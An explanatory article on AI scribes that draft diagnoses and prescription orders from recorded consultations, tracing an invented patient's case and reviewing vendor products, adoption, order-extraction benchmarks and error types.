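# AI that proposes diagnoses and prescriptions from clinical conversations, with physician sign-off

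## What happens between the clinic conversation and the sent prescription?

An ambient scribe is software that records a medical consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. Clinics bought these programs to spare physicians the typing. Since 2025, several vendors have added software features that prepare prescriptions and test requests from the same recording, and some products also suggest diagnoses. A physician then has to approve the result.

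A large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text, does the writing. Its output goes into the electronic health record (EHR), the clinic's digital patient file, which clinicians also use to send orders. An order is a formal instruction for a drug, test, scan or follow-up. A staged order is one that software has filled in but that has no effect until a clinician signs it. A proposal here is any diagnosis or order that the AI presents to the physician, and sign-off is the physician's approval of it. These proposals are a new kind of clinical decision support, the software that gives clinicians alerts or advice. Such software began with simple rules, such as a warning that two drugs clash.

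Physician sign-off is the main safeguard in this design. The main reason to doubt it is automation bias, in which a person relies on a machine's cue instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. This leads to commission errors, where the person follows wrong machine advice, and omission errors, where the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

### From the recording to the pharmacy counter

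Ruth Keller, an invented patient, is 62 and has had a cough and a fever for four days. Her chart lists rosacea, a skin condition, and a rash after penicillin. She also takes warfarin, a blood thinner, because of an old clot in her leg. A specialist at another hospital prescribes it, and her clinic's record does not show it. Her physician listens to her chest, hears crackles on the right and tells her she has pneumonia. The physician says she would normally prescribe amoxicillin, but because of the penicillin rash she will prescribe doxycycline, 100 milligrams twice a day for five days.

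A phone on the desk has recorded all this. In *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence*, the family physician Mara Gordon describes the routine in her own practice. She asks for consent and starts an app that uses speech recognition to distinguish the voices. After the visit, the software transcribes the recording and an LLM turns the transcript into a note. Gordon warns that scribes are known to confuse "I do" with "I do not", which in Ruth's case could erase the penicillin rash. The transcript also leaves out anything nobody says aloud, including the warfarin if Ruth doesn't mention it. A physician in Pennsylvania told KFF Health News, in *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*, that she now has to speak her examination findings so that the scribe can document them. Only the two people in the room can correct the transcript from memory, and most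 scribe companies, according to Gordon, delete the recording after a set period.

The LLM then drafts the note, selecting and condensing what was said and sometimes adding to it. KFF Health News gives the example of a note that has the doctor planning a referral to a neurologist, or a follow-up in two weeks, when the doctor may have said nothing of the kind. Kaiser Permanente, a health system that provides scribes to more than 25,000 clinicians, told the outlet that such inventions are "quite rare". Notes can also distort what was said. Gordon had a patient with metastatic cancer who did not believe the diagnosis, and her scribe's note stated as fact that he had been misdiagnosed. She caught the error because she reads each note before signing. Some products make this review easier by linking each statement to the transcript lines that support it. If an error slips through, other AI tools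 can later read the faulty note and spread the mistake through the chart, according to Eileen Kim, a specialist in clinical informatics whom Gordon interviewed.

The physician said "pneumonia" aloud during Ruth's visit, so the software doesn't have to infer the diagnosis, but it still has to link the doxycycline order to it. Suki (2025), a company that sells an ambient scribe, lists linking each order to the right diagnosis, whether already in the record or raised during the visit, among the hard parts of its order feature. Ruth's chart also contains rosacea, which physicians treat with doxycycline too, usually at a lower dose and for much longer, so the software could easily link the order to the wrong condition. A physician who reads the order can fix that mistake, but an omission is harder to notice. Ruth has had a blood clot before, and a clot in the lung can also cause cough and fever.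 If neither the physician nor the software raises that possibility, nothing on the screen will show that it was missed.

The software then builds the staged order. According to Suki, its software recognises the order in the conversation, extracts the details, fills in the directions, quantity, refills, frequency and duration, adds codes, and places the result in the EHR. Ruth's physician mentioned amoxicillin but ordered doxycycline, and a program that cannot tell a mention from a decision may stage the amoxicillin. The order also has to be matched to an entry in the clinic's drug list. DAX Copilot, another widely used scribe, sends each suggestion to the EHR, which matches it to the available options, according to Microsoft's help page *Manage orders in DAX Copilot for Epic*. Doxycycline comes in several salts and release forms, so "doxycycline 100 milligrams" can match more than one entry.

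The physician can stop any earlier error when she signs, provided she looks, but the software lets her sign without looking for long. *Order Sign-Off*, a help page from the large EHR vendor athenahealth, explains how to sign or deny prescriptions in batches. Oracle's *Sign Multiple Orders* describes a checkbox that selects every order on the page, after which the physician must review and address any messages about drug interactions. Those messages cover only drugs that the system has on file. Doxycycline can strengthen the effect of warfarin and raise the risk of bleeding, but Ruth's clinic has no warfarin on record, so no message appears. There is also reason to expect the catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that the reviewing physician stops or corrects, to fall as review becomes routine. "Humans stink at maintaining vigilance over time," Robert Wachter, who chairs the department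 of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told KFF Health News.

After the physician signs, the EHR transmits the prescription, and the pharmacist checks the dose, allergies and other drugs against the pharmacy's own file. If Ruth gets her warfarin from the same pharmacy, this check will show that it interacts with the antibiotic. The pharmacist can phone the prescriber or send the prescription back with a change request. Oracle's release notes, *Medications and Orders 26.04.01*, describe such requests arriving in the prescriber's inbox to be approved or denied. But the pharmacist has not examined Ruth and normally sees neither the transcript nor the note, so if the diagnosis is wrong, a correct dose of an antibiotic that suits that diagnosis will usually pass. Staff can also pick the wrong bottle or print the wrong label when dispensing. Ruth herself is the last check,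 since she may mention at the counter that she takes a blood thinner.

### How much the AI decides

Ruth's physician made every clinical decision in that story, and the software copied them. Other arrangements use much the same screens and ask for the same click, but leave more of the deciding to the AI:

1. *Order capture.* The AI fills in an order that the physician spoke aloud.
2. *Suggestion.* The AI proposes a diagnosis or a drug that the physician did not mention.
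3. *Asynchronous review.* The AI proposes the whole plan, and a physician who was not in the visit approves it later, as with ScopeAI, a system from the company Akido.
4. *Autonomous prescribing.* The AI issues the prescription alone, as Utah has allowed for certain renewals.

In order capture, the physician proofreads the order against a decision she has already made before signing it. If she chose doxycycline a few minutes ago, she can catch a misheard dose or an amoxicillin order she never gave. This check does little to catch her own wrong decision, because a faithful copy of it looks correct to her. She may also miss an order the software left out. Suki advertises that clinicians no longer have to keep a running mental list of every order they need to place, but a physician would use that list to notice that the chest X-ray she asked for never appeared on the screen.

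When the software suggests a diagnosis the physician hasn't made, she has no conclusion of her own to compare it with. Suppose she had only listened to Ruth's chest, and the software had proposed pneumonia and doxycycline by itself. To check this properly, she would still have to ask what else could explain the fever, look for the old clot, and consider which drugs Ruth takes. Automation bias is the temptation to accept the proposal, which arrives first, instead of doing this work. Her one great advantage is that Ruth is still in front of her and can answer questions.

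Asynchronous review lacks that advantage. The approving physician judges somebody else's plan for a patient they have not examined, perhaps largely from a summary written by the same software. If the penicillin rash is missing from the transcript, the summary and the prescription will be consistent with each other, but both will be wrong. In autonomous prescribing, no physician signs the individual prescription. People can approve the rules in advance and audit the results afterwards, but only the pharmacy can catch an error in Ruth's prescription before she gets the drug.

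So "a physician approves every order" can describe three different safeguards. Even with evidence that physicians reliably correct misheard doses, we would know little about whether they reject a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

### What is on sale

Order capture has been on the market since April 2025, when Suki announced what it called the industry's first feature for generating and staging prescription orders from a recorded visit, starting with athenahealth customers. Clinicians can accept, edit or reject each prescription before it goes to the EHR, where they review and sign it. Suki claims the feature saves time and reduces errors in order placement, but its announcement includes no error figures. In April the company expected to reach other large EHRs "in the coming weeks", but at the end of the year its *2025 in Review* still listed additional EHRs as "up next".

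In June 2025, Abridge, one of Suki's larger competitors, announced an early pilot that brought up medications from the conversation inside Epic, the most widely used EHR in American hospitals (Abridge, 2025). Abridge later extended the feature to laboratory tests, imaging, referrals, procedures and immunisations, according to its *Product Pulse*. Its chief executive, Shiv Rao, told The Infinite Loop, a publication of the cloud company Nebius, that "we can hear your orders, so we can place your prescriptions". Read literally, "place" would mean that the software sends them. The company's product pages are a better guide, and they describe draft orders that appear after the visit. In June 2026, the company still wrote of orders "for clinician review" (Abridge, 2026).

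Microsoft is the most cautious of the three. It calls its order suggestions "memory aids" and asks clinicians to speak clearly and with the intent to place an order. That advice makes physicians partly responsible for speaking in a way the software can interpret. It is relevant to Ruth's case, where the software may mistake thinking aloud about amoxicillin for an order.

Vendors also sell products that suggest diagnoses or medication orders. Ambience Healthcare's *The Only AI Platform Built for the Full Clinical Workflow* advertises a function that proposes medication orders during the visit, based on the patient's history, the current discussion and "best practices". Glass Health's *Next-Generation Ambient Scribing* promises software that produces a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms) and revises it while the patient is still talking. These are vendors'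 claims, but ASPE, the planning and evaluation office of the US health department, also found that some scribes identify potential diagnoses and suggest medication orders.

Vendors that began with capture are moving the same way. Abridge (2026) reported in August that more than half of its eligible clinicians use its decision support each month, four months after launch. Clinicians ask the tool questions, and its answers draw on the patient's chart and the conversation. If a physician asks which antibiotic suits Ruth and then speaks the answer aloud, the suggestion becomes a captured order, and nothing in the staged order itself would show where the idea came from. Descriptions of other products are ambiguous. Becker's Hospital Review's *athenahealth adds ambient scribe, AI copilot to EHR* reported that athenahealth's own scribe, due for user testing from February 2026, "drafts diagnoses"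 from conversations, which could mean copying the physician's diagnosis or supplying one.

### How many physicians use it

AI scribes are now common in the United States. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), a peer-reviewed study, found that 1,744 of the 2,784 hospitals using Epic, or 62.6%, had adopted one by June 2025. This is a loose measure, because it counts a hospital if its parent health system had installed a scribe or was still installing one. Health technology experts estimated for KFF Health News that only about a third of individual providers have access to a scribe. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports that only 32% of scribe users turned the tool on in more than half of their visits.

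In a survey by Doximity, a professional network for clinicians, 29% of physician members used voice-based documentation such as scribes in January 2026, up from 20% in April 2025, though Doximity cautions that its respondents may not represent physicians in general. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 17% used it for help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The association's headline figure of 81% is much less informative because it covers any of 17 uses of AI and includes the 9% of physicians who were unsure what their practice offers.

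Abridge says it handles more than 100 million conversations a year across over 300 health systems, and PYMNTS, a business news outlet, reports that the Cleveland Clinic used Ambience's scribe in more than 3.5 million patient encounters in the first year. All of these figures count scribes, conversations or broad categories of AI use. They don't count staged orders or separate the orders a physician spoke from those the software proposed.

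## How does a language model turn a transcript into a proposed diagnosis or order?

To capture an order, the software extracts what the physician ordered from the transcript, whereas to suggest one it has to work out what she should order. If Ruth Keller's doxycycline appears on the screen at the dose the physician ordered, the extraction has succeeded, even if the drug was a poor choice for a patient on warfarin.

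The same LLM can do both extraction and suggestion, but extraction is much easier to score. The right answer is in the conversation, so people can write an answer key. An answer key for suggestions is much less trustworthy because two good physicians may order different things for the same patient.

### From sound to a labelled transcript

Speech recognition combines an estimate of which sounds are in the recording with an estimate of which words tend to follow one another. Ordinary sentences contain plenty of context for predicting words, but drug names are harder to recognize because many are rare and sound alike. Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, give the example of losartan, a blood pressure drug, being transcribed as lorazepam, a sedative.

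Mishearing may still be a minor problem compared with things nobody says. The same researchers, all at Amazon, had an LLM draft notes from the transcripts of 3,000 primary-care visits in US hospitals, then compared the drafts with the notes in the patients' records. The drafts contained fewer than half of the facts in those notes. Of the missing facts, 32.9% existed only in the chart, and another 32.0% were examination findings or measurements that nobody had spoken. A further 14.9% were in the transcript, but the drafting model left them out. Speech recognition errors accounted for 0.8%. These percentages are rough because an LLM assigned the causes and no human relabelled the facts. The audit also counted missing facts rather than false ones, so it doesn't measure how often a wrong drug name ended up in a note.

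The software also has to label who is speaking, usually by grouping stretches of speech with similar voices. If Ruth says "amoxicillin, twice a day, like last time" and the software attributes the line to her physician, her request will look like a prescription in the transcript.

Even correct speaker labels don't show whose health is being discussed. *MedGraph* (2026), a system that tracks a patient's condition over long dialogues, instructs its model that a line labelled "Patient" may describe the health of a parent, a child or a friend. If Ruth mentions that her husband takes lisinopril, the model shouldn't add the drug to her medication list.

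### Finding the orders

Vendors rarely publish the instructions they give their models. The best public view of order extraction comes from MEDIQA-OE, a 2025 competition in which teams built programs to pull orders out of doctor-patient conversations. Its organisers, who work at Microsoft, describe it in *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025).

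In one worked example, a doctor tells a patient that he has acute heart failure. The doctor wants to put him on Lasix, a drug that makes the body shed fluid, at 40 milligrams a day. This counts as an order because the prescription is new. The doctor also orders a blood test for the patient's diabetes, then proposes to continue omeprazole for his reflux at 20 milligrams a day. The omeprazole doesn't count as an order, even though the doctor states a drug, dose and frequency as with Lasix, because the patient already takes it and the doctor hasn't explicitly renewed the prescription.

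A program that only searched for drug names and doses would get this wrong, because it would miss the difference between "put you on" and "continue". Sometimes the words alone don't settle which is meant. If the patient has run out of refills, "let's continue" might mean that he needs a new prescription today. Only the chart would show that, and the competition didn't give the programs a chart.

For each order, the program has to fill in four fields. The description says what the doctor ordered. The order type is medication, lab, imaging or follow-up. The reason is the medical problem behind the order, and it can stay empty. The provenance is the list of transcript lines on which the order rests. For Ruth, a correct result might look like this (the line numbers are invented):

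```
{
  "description": "doxycycline 100 milligrams twice a day for five days",
  "order_type": "medication",
  "reason": "pneumonia",
  "provenance": [84, 86]
}
```

The prompt is the set of instructions that the model receives along with the transcript. *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the competition's data, includes a basic prompt for this task. The prompt assigns the model the role of an experienced medical scribe, defines the four fields, gives a sample order for a chest scan, and specifies an empty list if the conversation contains no orders. The transcript follows. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. As it writes the list, the model also determines whether the amoxicillin was an order, with no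 separate module for that decision.

This is why the wording of the prompt matters. The winning team, WangLab, gave GPT-4 long, detailed instructions, with rules and examples for every type of order. The runner-up, silver_shaw, had Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse the conversation, criticise its analysis, and then write the list.

Another approach is to make the model label the status of each clinical action it finds. *AegisVox* (2026), a paper on protecting privacy in recorded speech, has GPT-5.4 mark each action as ordered, considered, stopped, continued and so on. Ruth's amoxicillin should be marked "considered", and ordinary software could then keep it off the order screen. The prompt also requires an exact quote from the transcript for every action. A text search can confirm that the quote exists, which catches orders the model made up. It would still miss a misreading, such as marking the amoxicillin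 as ordered, because the physician did say "amoxicillin".

### Getting a usable format

The four-field layout above is JSON, a text format that other software can read. A stray comma or missing bracket can make the whole list unreadable. In the dataset paper, Corbeil and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4.1 frequently broke the format, often by listing line numbers endlessly in the provenance field. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini failed at most 1% of the time. Small models that anyone can download had trouble in 10 to 20% of cases without examples in the prompt, and in 1 to 4% with them.

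WangLab avoided the problem with constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the required format as the model writes. This guarantees a readable order but not a correct one, since "lasix 400 milligrams a day" can be valid JSON even if the dose is wrong.

Karim and Uzuner (2025), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-OE 2025*, took a simpler approach with Llama 4, an open model from Meta. The model kept adding extra fields and commentary when they asked for strict JSON, so they asked for comma-separated lines instead and wrote a script to clean up the results. The script removed stray text, filled gaps with a marker for "missing", checked that the line numbers existed, and discarded any order it couldn't repair. Discarding an order loses a few points in a competition, but in a clinic it would mean that a chest X-ray the physician asked for disappeared before she saw the screen,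 with no warning unless the designers had added one.

### From a line of text to a staged order

To send "doxycycline 100 milligrams twice a day for five days" to a pharmacy, the software must match the phrase to a specific product in the clinic's drug list and put the strength, form, route, frequency and quantity in separate fields. MEDIQA-OE doesn't test this step, so its scores don't measure how often software picks the wrong product.

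One way to do the matching is to let the LLM write the entry's code itself. This is risky because the model can produce a code that looks right and doesn't exist. The alternative is to let the LLM name the item and have a search program look it up. The search program converts the phrase and each list entry into vectors, long lists of numbers that represent meaning, and ranks the entries by cosine similarity:

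similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The program can only return entries from the list.

Published tests of this idea mostly concern diagnosis codes rather than drugs. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* (Sarvari, 2025) compared the two approaches on 958 hospital admissions, using GPT-4.1. On average, direct prompting found 18.0% of the billed codes per admission, and the lookup found 20.6%. However, the lookup proposed about 143 codes per admission, while hospitals had billed about nine. The test was hard because the records lacked clinical notes, but a list that long would still be impractical for choosing a prescription.

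Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that lookup works best when the text already spells out the item. On artificial cases made from the official descriptions of diagnosis codes, a lookup program scored 69.8 out of 100, against 43.8 for their LLM without lookup. On transcripts of real visits, where people don't talk in the language of those descriptions, the LLM scored higher, at 31.4 against 20.7 for the lookup program.

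Nurses' dictations are easier to process than conversations because the nurse states observations to be recorded. Corbeil and colleagues had models match such dictations to the rows of hospital charting tables. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 averaged 92.4 across three hospitals. These dictations were also short, whereas the conversations in the order competition averaged around 100 turns. Microsoft's advice to speak clearly and with the intent to place an order makes sense because it brings the consultation a little closer to dictation.

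For Ruth, a lookup would probably find doxycycline at 100 milligrams. But the list may hold several versions with nearly identical descriptions, and similarity of meaning is a poor way to choose between them. A lookup also can't correct a mishearing, because if the transcript contains "lorazepam" by mistake, the program will find a valid entry for lorazepam.

Safety checks come next, and these usually use fixed rules rather than a language model. The EHR checks the new drug against a table of drug interactions and the patient's recorded allergies. This can catch some of the LLM's mistakes. If the software wrongly picks amoxicillin for Ruth, the penicillin rash in her chart should trigger a warning, as long as someone entered it as an allergy and not only in a note.

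Finally, the software stages the order for signature. The order may now contain details that nobody mentioned. For example, the software can calculate that two capsules a day for five days makes ten capsules, and the number of refills may come from a default setting. The physician approves those values too when she signs, so comparing the order with her memory of the visit isn't quite enough to check it.

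### How accurate is extraction?

Corbeil and colleagues report that the competition's test set had 100 conversations containing 255 orders. Karim and Uzuner's breakdown of the 100 practice conversations also adds up to 255, so the figure may belong to that set. The conversations were simulated, and medically trained annotators wrote the answer key, listing the orders as a doctor would enter them after the visit. Their agreement was 0.768. Karim and Uzuner give this as a kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Even trained people don't always agree on what the doctor ordered, so no program can be expected to get a perfect score.

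The scoring starts by pairing each proposed order with the order in the key whose description shares the most words. The match score then counts how many orders found a partner, without looking at whether the details are right. It's an F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of proposed orders that have a partner, with recall (R), the share of real orders that do:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The description and reason scores measure word overlap, and the provenance score measures line-number overlap. An unmatched order lowers these three scores too.

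| Team | Model | Match | Description | Reason | Type | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WangLab | GPT-4 | 81.8 | 66.8 | 29.5 | 81.5 | 63.0 |
| silver_shaw | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4 | 64.1 | 41.3 | 74.7 | 60.4 |
| MISo KeaneBeanz | Qwen3 32B | 73.4 | 58.0 | 35.6 | 71.6 | 48.4 |
| EXL Health AI Lab | MedGemma 27B | 67.7 | 54.5 | 30.5 | 66.2 | 52.5 |
| MasonNLP | Llama 4 | 55.5 | 39.1 | 19.8 | 50.9 | 41.3 |
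| HerTrials | Llama 3.2 | 31.2 | 19.6 | 9.0 | 29.6 | 5.6 |
| Organisers' baseline | GPT-4o | 63.6 | 39.5 | 20.4 | 59.3 | 1.0 |

If WangLab's misses and extras were equally common, a match score of 81.8 would mean that the program missed about 18 of every 100 real orders and that about 18 of every 100 orders it proposed had no match in the key. Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. In the dataset paper, Corbeil and colleagues noticed that models sometimes merged several lab tests into one order when the doctor had listed them together. The scorer counts that as an omission, although a physician would still see the tests on her screen.

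The description score has a worse problem, because it treats all words as equally important. Suppose the key contains "lasix 40 milligrams a day" and the program writes "lasix 400 milligrams a day". Four of the five words agree, so precision, recall and the F1 score are all 0.8. The order also counts as a full match. If the program instead writes "furosemide 40 mg daily", which is the same dose under the drug's generic name, the only shared word is "40". Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/5, and the F1 score is about 0.22. The tenfold overdose scores more than three times as high as the correct prescription. A maximum-dose rule in the EHR might not catch the error, because physicians give some patients several hundred milligrams of this drug.

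For the same reason, WangLab's score of 66.8 could reflect a few dangerous doses or many harmless differences in wording. The low scores for reasons are also ambiguous, because a correct reason can share few words with the answer key, and about a fifth of the annotated orders had no reason.

The provenance score is easier to interpret, and it matters for the physician's review because clicking on an order should take her to the lines of the transcript that support it. The organisers' GPT-4o baseline got almost none of these lines right, while WangLab reached 63.0, so better prompting and constrained decoding help. A physician who relied on WangLab's line numbers would still often read an incomplete or wrong passage.

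Karim and Uzuner read individual orders from their Llama 4 system to see what its errors looked like. In one practice conversation, the doctor wanted a white blood cell count in two to three weeks. The system proposed "complete blood work", which left out both the specific test and the date. It also misread "two to three weeks" as referring to a follow-up visit. In another conversation, it proposed an email follow-up in one month when the doctor had ordered only medication. For a cholesterol test, it cited line 100 of the transcript but missed line 98, which was also part of the evidence.

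On the test set, Karim and Uzuner could check only the form of the proposed orders, because the organisers hadn't released the answer key. Of these, 4.7% had no description, 13.3% had no reason and 10.8% had no line numbers. Eight had a type, such as surgery or referral, that wasn't one of the four allowed. Eleven descriptions contained text that wasn't in the transcript.

Those percentages imply that the program proposed roughly 430 orders. If the key holds about 255, at least 170 of the proposals had no counterpart in it. Only eleven proposals contained text from outside the transcript, so most of the surplus must have come from things people said. Karim and Uzuner report that the program sometimes split one order into several, and it may also have picked up drugs that patients were already taking. A physician reviewing this output would spend much of her time deleting orders.

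This was one of the weaker systems in the competition, so its error rate isn't a good guide to that of commercial products. The kinds of errors it made are more likely to carry over. A vague test name or a missing date is easy to overlook because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

### Do newer models do better?

One published result uses a 2026 model, and it's hard to interpret. Cohen and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the competition's test set with the organisers' simple prompt, and it got a match score of 70.1. That is higher than the organisers' GPT-4o baseline of 63.6 but well below the 81.8 that WangLab got with the much older GPT-4.

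The prompts were very different and the scoring itself seems to be part of the problem, so the scores don't show that models have got worse. When Cohen and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the correct orders and let it rewrite its list, it still scored only 76.4. They attribute this to noise in the writing and the scoring rather than missing information. But WangLab scored higher without seeing the answers, so 76.4 can't be the limit of the task and is more likely the limit of this prompt and procedure. There seems to be no published score for a 2026 model with instructions as detailed as WangLab's, and MEDIQA left order extraction out of its 2026 competitions.

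The same study found that vague or missing details lowered the model's score more than simulated mishearings did. The researchers altered about 20% of each transcript in different ways and ran the model again. Mishearings lowered the match score only from 70.1 to 67.4. Replacing explicit details with vague references, such as "same as last time" for a drug and its dose, lowered it to 54.0. Putting the doctor's words into lay language, so that a named cholesterol test became "some bloodwork", lowered it to 52.2, and deleting relevant lines lowered it to 51.3.

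The small effect of mishearing is not very reassuring, because the match score ignores whether the details are right. An order for lorazepam could still match one for losartan if the dose and frequency agree. The vague references are a real difficulty, though, because doctors and patients who know each other use them all the time.

A program could prompt the physician to clarify vague phrases such as "same as last time". Cohen and colleagues tested this with a simulated clinician that gave answers of up to five words. After at most five questions, the score on the vague transcripts rose from 54.0 to 69.1, but the score on the unaltered transcripts did not improve. The simulated clinician had the answer key and no time pressure, so a busy physician would probably help less.

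### Suggesting what nobody ordered

To suggest a diagnosis or order, the software has to combine what Ruth says in the transcript with medical knowledge, which it can take from the LLM's training, a collection of documents, or both.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes Medsys, a Spanish system that proposes diagnoses while the consultation is still going on. The software transcribes the conversation and passes the text to a coordinating program, which calls on two agents (LLM components with separate tasks). A diagnostic agent proposes conditions that could explain the symptoms. A research agent searches more than 1,000 clinical guidelines accepted by Spanish medical associations for relevant advice. The screen then shows a changing list of possible diagnoses with short justifications,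 along with suggested questions and examinations, all of which the physician is free to ignore.

The guideline search uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt for the model to use. This allowed the developers to use GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini without training the models further on medicine. The system needs fast models because it calls them repeatedly to keep up with the conversation.

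In the published study, Medsys used only the dialogue, so its input would include Ruth's old blood clot only if someone mentioned it, though Medsys might prompt the physician to ask. In simulated consultations, physicians using Medsys listed the correct diagnosis more often than physicians without it. An employee of the company that makes Medsys co-wrote the paper.

Sarvari, whose company sells an assistant for clinicians, describes a method for writing treatment plans called GARAG. GPT-4.1 first reads the patient's record and lists possible diagnoses. For each diagnosis, the software searches a collection of 9,559 articles from StatPearls, a medical reference work, and takes the four most relevant passages. GPT-4.1 then receives the patient's data again with these passages and writes a plan with tests, treatments, risks and references.

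Searching by diagnosis keeps the results focused. A search for "pneumonia" returns passages about pneumonia, while a search using Ruth's entire record would also bring up passages about her rosacea and her rash. But the software only looks up the diagnoses on GPT-4.1's first list. If Ruth has a clot in her lung and the list omits it, the software never looks up how to rule one out, and the finished plan will cite respectable sources for treating the wrong disease. Those citations make the plan look well supported, but they only support the treatment for pneumonia and are not evidence that Ruth has it.

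Sarvari's test doesn't address this problem. Medically qualified members of the team wrote 21 cases and ran each three times, and an LLM judged the results. Of the 63 plans, 62 passed, and the other failed because a reference was out of order. Three of the four criteria concerned the citations, and the fourth was whether the plan was appropriate for the diagnoses presented, not whether those diagnoses were right.

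*CAREAgent* (Hou, Huai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes complete orders from hospital records rather than conversations. A drug order includes the name, dose, route, frequency, duration, rationale and priority. The model assesses the patient's condition, settles on a diagnosis, writes the orders and ranks them by urgency, and it can consult outside clinical tools as it works. On cases from a source not used in training, its precision was 32.5%, its recall was 40.0% and its F1 score was 31.9, compared with 31.0 for the best competing system.

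The way they trained the model raises a question about the rationales it writes. In the second stage of training, each attempt earned a reward calculated as

R = 0.1 × format + 0.3 × reasoning + 0.6 × answer

where each part is +1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and an LLM judges the reasoning and the answer. Correct orders with flawed reasoning earn 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.4. Wrong orders with sound reasoning earn 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.2. It's sensible to care most about the orders, but the model can therefore do fairly well in training with a bad explanation for a good order. A physician who reads the rationale to decide whether to sign should keep that in mind.

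About two thirds of the orders the model proposed had no match in the reference answers, but an unmatched order can still be good medicine. If the reference lists one suitable antibiotic and the model proposes another, the model gets no credit, just as if it had proposed a drug the patient is allergic to. A clinician has to read the record and judge the order to tell these cases apart.

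## How often are the proposals wrong, and in what ways?

In tests published in mid-2026, LLMs got about 70 to 80% of the details right when their notes from simulated hospital rounds were compared with the conversations. When treatment advice from LLMs and clinical AI tools was compared with what specialists would do, between 3 and 25% of cases, depending on the system, contained an error that could seriously harm the patient. In both tests, the AI left things out more often than it put wrong things in, and physicians may miss these omissions if they mainly check what is on the screen.

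### Where the errors start

Some errors occur when the software transcribes speech incorrectly. If a physician prescribes 15 milligrams a day of prednisone, a steroid, and the software transcribes the dose as 50, the order will still look normal, because physicians prescribe both doses for different conditions. Software also confuses drug names. One AI scribe in England replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026). The article relays the Guardian's report on cases gathered by Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog.

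Losing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In another of the English cases, a test result read "null demyelination", which means no sign of the nerve damage behind diseases such as multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient ended up with a diagnosis of demyelination. The software can also miss spoken corrections. Ruth Keller's physician might say "once a day" and then correct herself to "twice a day". If the software uses the first version, Ruth will get half the doxycycline her physician intended.

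The software can also mistake a drug the patient already takes for a new order. Suppose Ruth mentions that she takes amlodipine for her blood pressure, and the software drafts a prescription for it. She already has a bottle at home, perhaps labeled with a brand name she doesn't recognize as the same drug, and she could end up taking both.

Other orders and instructions have no basis in the conversation. One English scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue Prozac, an antidepressant, when the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. An invented drug can do harm long after the visit, because the next physician may see it in the record and renew it. Scribes can also leave out instructions that the doctor did give. In one case, a specialist told a patient to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication, but the scribe's summary didn't include it.

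Finally, the software can copy everything correctly and reason well, and still propose the wrong drug because the transcript lacks the decisive fact. Nitrofurantoin is a common antibiotic for bladder infections, but it works poorly and becomes more toxic when the kidneys are failing, and few patients mention their kidney function. Doxycycline could suit a younger woman with Ruth's pneumonia, but physicians usually avoid it in pregnancy, and she may not have mentioned that she is pregnant or may not know. A transcript can also miss signs that nobody says aloud. If Ruth is too breathless to finish her sentences, she may need a hospital bed, but her transcript could look much like that of someone with a mild case.

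Where the physician has to look depends on the error:

| Error | What she sees on the screen | Where she can find the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard drug or number | A wrong order that may look normal | Her memory of the visit, or the recording if it still exists |
| Lost negation or correction | A wrong order or diagnosis | The transcript, or the original test result |
| Old drug taken for a new order | An extra order | The transcript and the patient's medication list |
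| Invented item | An extra order or statement | The transcript, where nothing supports it |
| Missing item | Nothing | Her own list of what she meant to order, or the whole transcript |
| Decisive fact not in the transcript | An order that looks right | The chart, a test, or the patient |

Links from each order to the transcript help the physician catch an invented drug, because no line in the transcript supports it. They do little to catch a misheard drug, because the transcript contains the same mistake. If an item is missing, the physician has no order to click on. Even if Ruth's kidneys were failing, the links would confirm only that the order fits the conversation.

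### Errors in scribe notes

In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (July 2026), Verma, Bains and colleagues had LLMs write daily notes from simulated rounds, in which an intensive care team discusses its patients. They first revised their prompt on one case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on that case was 57% with the first version, 74% with the third and 69% with the fourth and final one. They then ran the final prompt on five cases, including the one used to revise it, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both of which were already old when the study was published.

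Two physicians broke each transcript into separate details, such as a lab value or an instruction about a drug, and added any unsupported statements they found in the notes. Together with a third physician, they then classified every detail:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 69.1% | 80.3% |
| Missing | 21.6% | 9.3% |
| Partly wrong or incomplete | 7.9% | 6.4% |
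| Not supported by the transcript | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| Average length of note | 535 words | 1,094 words |

The newer model left out less than half as much as the older one, but its notes were twice as long, so a physician would have twice as much to read before signing. It also added more unsupported statements, although with only five cases that difference could be due to chance. Its longer notes contained more unsupported statements than its shorter ones.

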